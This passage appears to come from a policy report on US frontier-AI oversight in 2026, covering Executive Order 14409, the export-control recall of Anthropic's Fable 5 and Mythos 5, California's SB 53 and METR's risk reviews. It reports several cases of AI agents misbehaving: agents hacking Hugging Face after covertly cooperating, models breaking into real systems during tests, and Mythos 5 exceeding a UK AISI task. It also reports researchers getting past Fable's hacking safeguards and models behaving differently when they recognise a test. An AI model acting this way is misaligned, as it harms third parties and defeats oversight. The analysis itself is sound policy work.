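- **Benchmarks:** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have already built classified tests of hacking ability and chosen a threshold.
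- **Designation:** The developer asks whether its unfinished model is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
- **Early access:** If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days, starting on 1 September.
- **Trusted partners:** The developer and the government choose the first users together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. These users get the model on 1 October.
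- **Public release:** The developer chooses the date.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same interpretation. The government and its chosen partners could therefore have a model for much longer than a month before the public does. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

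The order gave officials no power to block a model. It states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or clearance before release. But that clause limits only Section 3, and another preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic.

The table compares the order with Biden's memorandum of October 2024.

| | Biden's memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
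|---|---|---|
| Main contact for companies | AI Safety Institute | Not named; NIST has only a consulting role |
| Subjects of tests | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; malicious behavior by a model acting alone | Cyber capabilities |
| Which models | Frontier models, at least two within 180 days | Those above a classified threshold |
| Government's role in choosing first users | None | Helps the developer select trusted partners |
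| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The order kept voluntary testing and made the classified cyber tests that Biden had told the NSA to prepare by February 2025 central to it. It went beyond his program by giving officials a part in choosing a model's first users, but it was narrower because it covered only hacking. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order is ambiguous, since several agencies develop the benchmarks, but the director appears to have the final word. The federation proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted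 partners. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do well on them and hostile hackers could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. That reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing which hospitals, banks or software companies get a model first.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

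Established news outlets have confirmed the main facts. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and described it in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could produce the same code, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The administration's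 complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials thought the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the recall denied attackers very little. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a method for exposing minor flaws would lead to one for exposing serious flaws. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, which would have given officials an earlier chance to find the problem.

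On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to organizations on a list that he could change "at any time". The list had more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help the testers, and computing power for joint research.

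In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported the government having the power to stop a release as part of a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that Lutnick's letter did not meet that standard.

### The legal basis for the recall

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that particular exports need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so the letter affected Anthropic's own staff.

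Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The export regulations also allow BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

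The law firm's analysis suggests three weaknesses:

- **The item:** The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use something else. The letter did not identify what Anthropic's models were required for.
- **The export:** Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet, and the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Under the BIS opinions that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, remote access of this kind was not an export. A pending bill to change that suggests that many members of Congress thought BIS lacked the power.
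- **The countries:** The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, so a Canadian accountant needed a license as much as a Chinese officer did.

The 2018 act's emerging-technology power avoids the last problem because it is not limited to certain countries, but it still applies only to exports, and Commerce had a weak case on that point. On 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, questioned Lutnick about this use of export controls in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

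Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's authority. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to make a broad argument like this one. Lutnick lifted the controls within weeks, which left the company with little to gain and made a ruling on the main legal question less likely.

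The recall went far beyond Biden's program. His diffusion rule would have restricted exports of model weights but still let foreign customers use the models over the internet. His officials had no plan to withdraw a model already on the market.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Some accounts attribute the request to Commerce, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes it to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant agency had tested and approved it.

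OpenAI confirmed that it had started with a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In public, OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
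| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Legal force | License requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| First users allowed | More than 100 US organizations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 partners |
| General release | 1 July, for Fable 5, after 19 days offline | 9 July, after a 13-day preview |

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. But a week earlier, according to CyberScoop, Lutnick had written that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

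The official was right about the law, since nothing obliged OpenAI to agree, but in practice the request was hard to refuse. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and everyone in the industry knew what had happened to Fable. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the recall, so fear of the same treatment was probably not its only reason for agreeing.

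The request went beyond Biden's testing agreements, which gave officials no role in choosing customers.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409 at about the time it was due. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller companies came to Washington to discuss it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the document they reviewed the current draft, so officials may still have been willing to change it.

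The White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that releases a model early has followed it, and smaller developers cannot prepare for a process they may have to go through later. Biden's program would have kept some test results classified, but he had ordered the institute to issue guidance for developers on managing risks.

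The focus on hacking ability soon looked too narrow. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models. A benchmark of hacking skill does not measure whether a model will hack without instructions, which was one of the dangers Biden had told the institute to test for in his memorandum.

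In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. This approach was close to that of the voluntary commitments the companies made in 2023. The administration did not explain how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

### CAISI's reports and independence

CAISI lost much of its independence in the same months. On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, as summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the pause. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. The pause was still in effect in November.

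During the dispute over Fable, Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had paused publication of its findings, so the public had only Anthropic's summary of a test of its own product.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired the first in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST then took over as acting director. In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

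On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

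The Associated Press gave a similar account in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which ABC News published on 8 November. Two anonymous former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. The former officials' account is credible because it fits the October report, which relied on current officials who had no obvious reason to criticize the change.

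Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought the center might gain influence and perhaps more money, which would help because its budget was still $10 million a year. Closer ties also help when officials must decide within days what to do about a dangerous model. But a tester that answers to the officials negotiating over a release is under pressure to produce results that suit the negotiation, and when it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has given in.

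Trump kept Biden's testers and gave them more models to examine, but stopped the public reports and moved the main decisions elsewhere. He did not need Congress's approval because the center still had no authorizing statute.

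## How much a Harris administration would have changed

By December 2026, the continued course would have differed most from the actual course in what federal officials knew about large training runs. The laws Congress had enacted would have been almost the same. The table's entries for the actual course are documented, and those for the continued course are inferred unless marked speculative.

| Instrument | Continued course | Actual course | Difference in timing | Difference in legal force | Openness to the public |
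|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies keep answering surveys; final rule between March and July 2025 (speculative) | Duty ends on 20 January 2025 | About 22 months of reports that the actual course lacked | Binding under Harris, absent under Trump | Reports secret under Harris |
| Cloud | Final rule in late 2025, some customer checks only in late 2026 (speculative) | No final cloud rule; licenses for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, from November 2026 | Up to a year earlier, for a different problem | Harris could require identification and reports; Trump can refuse a license | Little either way |
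| Testing | Agreements with Google and Microsoft in 2025; classified tests, perhaps late | Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, allowing classified tests | About a year earlier | Voluntary in both, apart from the June 2026 license letter to Anthropic | More reports under Harris; Trump's officials paused them in June 2026 |
| Codification | Probably no law by the end of 2026 | No law | None | None | None |

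The largest difference would have been the reporting duty. After Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal rule required developers to tell the government what they were training. Under Harris, they would still have had to answer Commerce's questions, but officials could not have delayed a model because of the answers.

In June 2026, Trump's officials made Anthropic withdraw two models, using more legal force than anything in Biden's program. Harris would have had the same export powers. She would also have faced Mythos that spring, because the reconstruction keeps the capability shocks of 2026. If the model was above the 10^26 threshold, her officials would have learned of the training run months ahead and had more time to agree with Anthropic on its release. Whether they would have sent a letter like Lutnick's is speculative.

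### What reporting laws have revealed so far

The government has not published the responses to the January 2024 BIS survey, so the best evidence of what federal reports would have revealed comes from places with similar laws.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

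Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the reporting rule. It counts reinforcement learning toward the total, which BIS had left unclear, but it can still miss the many 2026 models below the threshold. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's technology department may advise legislators on redefining which companies the law covers.

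SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. It did so because the law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury (Goodwin, 2025), and the hack hurt nobody.

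A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack, so there was at least an argument for applying that clause.

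Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho in September that Newsom had been wrong to prefer the narrower one. OpenAI had already asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Later in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

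In response to the law's disclosure rules, Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that this document was weaker and contained no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Penalties for breaking published promises give companies a reason to promise less, and a federal rule could have had the same effect.

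A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, because its staff were collecting transcripts to share with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. A 15-day reporting deadline like SB 53's would not have revealed the fourth case sooner, because the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic found it.

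California will publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports under SB 53 in 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still treated basic matters as undecided, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public.

New York's RAISE Act has produced no filings because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53. Much of what companies disclose under it will therefore already be public. The act's main addition is a new office within the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*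 (2026). The office could correct a badly written requirement without waiting for the legislature.

The European Union's requirements for AI companies are the closest match to the reporting rule. Since August 2025, a company has had to notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission says its AI Office has received information and held technical discussions with developers to improve their practices, but little of what they discussed is public.

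In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August. The AI Office can now demand access to a model, require changes or ask a company to withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission still tries discussion first, and no fine under these duties appears to have been made public by December. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

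The European experience suggests that BIS would have learned a good deal, almost none of which would have become public. BIS would have received advance notice of training runs and large clusters, which SB 53 does not require. The reporting would have been less useful for incidents. If BIS had sent OpenAI questions on 22 July 2026, after that month's quarterly notice, the answers would have been due on 21 August, weeks after OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face attack.

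### Whether the same laws would have passed under Harris

The European law would have been the same, because the EU adopted it before the 2024 election.

SB 53 would probably have passed too. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice when he vetoed SB 1047, more than a month before the election. Senator Scott Wiener used that group's recommendations to expand SB 53 in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. None of this depended on who was president, and Newsom had already rejected the view that California should leave AI regulation entirely to Washington.

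Harris would have changed the argument over the bill, though. If BIS had finished its rule by July 2025, companies could have told Newsom that SB 53 duplicated a federal requirement. Industry lobbying had already weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). But Amodei recalled that supporting SB 53 had been "politically perilous" for Anthropic, and it would presumably have been less so under a president who favored some regulation. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version.

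It is less certain that New York's RAISE Act would have become law under Harris. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Given those doubts, she might have preferred to wait for a friendly federal government to act.

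Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes state regulation as filling a gap left by the lack of federal legislation, and Congress would probably have left the same gap under Harris. State and federal rules could still have worked together, since New York's final act lets its new office accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's, but whether it would have done so under Harris is speculative.

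If the state laws had passed anyway, the reporting rule would have added less than the opening table implies, since companies would already have been publishing their safety frameworks. If the federal rule had displaced those laws, reports that only officials could read might have replaced the published frameworks, leaving the public with less information than it has now.

### METR's review and what earlier testing could have added

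Anthropic's safety reporting in 2026 went well beyond what any law required. In August it published a Risk Report on catastrophic dangers from its models. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one case in the company's report involved unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, then reviewed the company's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer did not intend.

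Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

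The conclusion is reassuring, but the reason for it is worrying because it gets weaker as models become more capable. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research and was published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the risk was low, but also that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a related study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company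 wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers. Gyges's criticism is a strong one against relying on METR alone, but it also applies in part to the AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff would have worked for the government, but they too would have needed the company's consent for access.

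The best example of what a government tester can add comes from Britain. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own investigation in October. The test gave outsiders more evidence about how the model behaves when it has a difficult goal and an internet connection. But the institute had deliberately left that connection on, so its test also caused the problem it reported. The institute has since changed its standard practice.

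Two more years of well-supported American testing could have helped most with measuring capabilities, since METR's conclusion depended on them. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A government team that had been building such tasks since 2024 might have come closer to finding that limit. The team would also have tested for malicious behavior by models acting alone, as Biden's memorandum had ordered.

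The gain would still have been modest. In reality, CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations, and Harris would probably have had little more money for testing before 2026. She could have kept the institute's staff and continued its public reports. Her testers would have had difficulty ruling out misalignment, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among its limitations.

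### From a reporting rule to lower risk

The reporting rule would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe only if Commerce adopted it, Congress and the courts let it stand, it covered the models that mattered, it gave officials new information, and someone acted on that information. The table gives two sets of assumed probabilities for these conditions. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions were met. The figures are illustrations rather than estimates from data, and are useful mainly for comparing the conditions.

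| Link | Cautious | Hopeful | Cautious total if only this link improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce adopts the rule | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.3% |
| The rule survives | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| It covers the right models | 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.8% |
| Reports reveal something new | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9.1% |
| Someone acts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.8% |

The cautious figures give

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0648, or about 6%.

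The hopeful figures give

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.2394, or about 24%.

Action is the most important link, because raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 affects the result more than any other single change in the table. The rule was also weakest there, since BIS could ask questions but could not order a fix. Officials can act quickly when something alarms them, as when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5's release. But his officials were reacting to a private warning from Amazon, and they had to use a contested power over exports.

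Both figures for coverage look too high for 2026, because most of that year's Claude models were below the threshold. If coverage is 0.5, the cautious total falls to 3.6% and the hopeful one to 12.6%. BIS could have made up much of that loss by surveying developers below the threshold. Adoption of a final rule also matters less than it appears to in the table, because officials could have used the same survey power to collect similar information without one.

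How likely BIS was to learn something new would have depended on the company. Anthropic disclosed so much voluntarily that a federal report might have added little about its safety problems. BIS would have learned more from developers that publish less, and more about training plans that no company likes to reveal.

These totals are the chances that the rule leads to some action, and an action may not remove much danger. If such an action removed a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, the rule would have reduced that risk by about 0.6% of its existing level in the cautious case and 2.4% in the hopeful one. The calculation leaves out possible harm from the rule itself, such as hackers stealing a government list of the largest clusters.

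### The disagreement over what was lost

Some former Biden officials and safety groups argue that the United States gave up time, staff and visibility. In February 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to fire NIST's probationary employees, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the cuts would badly damage the government's ability to study AI safety. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, objected to the secrecy of the 2026 testing framework.

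The argument about time is clearest in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, who include Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a Commerce Department official under Biden. They defend California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before officials have to make harder decisions. The same argument applies equally to the federal reports that stopped in January 2025. A government that had received reports since 2024 would have had a series to compare when Mythos appeared.

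The best argument that a Harris administration would not have changed much is that the federal government recovered much of what it lost. CAISI kept testing, and by May 2026 it had agreements with more companies than the institute had in 2024. The reporting rule would not have given the public more visibility either. This argument is persuasive on testing. It is weaker on staff, because the center lost two directors in 2026, and on reporting, because nothing replaced the rule at the federal level.

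Critics of Biden's program have made almost opposite complaints. Representative Bill Foster thought a bill to establish the institute would be "noise" without more money. David Sacks worried that a lower computing threshold would burden startups. Newsom objected to rules based on the size of models, and judging by the models of 2026, he was largely right.

Supporters can answer the complaint about cost most easily, because the reporting rule required little paperwork. They also have a fair answer to the complaint that the rule was weak. A government can start by collecting information and add stronger powers later, as the EU did when it required reports for a year before its enforcement powers began. But the EU had already written those powers into law, whereas Harris would have needed Congress to pass them. The criticism of the threshold is the hardest to answer. A Harris administration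 could have lowered the threshold, but only if officials had noticed in time that it was missing important models.

Another argument is that Republicans accepted government testing in 2026 because their own president proposed it. Ted Cruz had opposed the institute in 2024 as an extension of Biden's regulation. Two years later Ted Budd, another Republican senator, asked the White House why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. If Harris had ordered the same tests, more Republicans might have treated them as the start of a licensing system and tried to cut the funding.

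The strongest reply is that Mythos changed minds and would have done so under either president. Some Republicans, including Todd Young and Mike Rounds, had supported the institute well before Mythos, and voluntary testing did not need a vote in Congress. Trump's backing did not get Young's bill passed.

The argument about party loyalty is more convincing when applied to whether testing would have lasted. A Republican elected in 2028 could have canceled Harris's program by order, as Trump canceled Biden's, and would have had more political reason to do so than to end a program that Trump had created.
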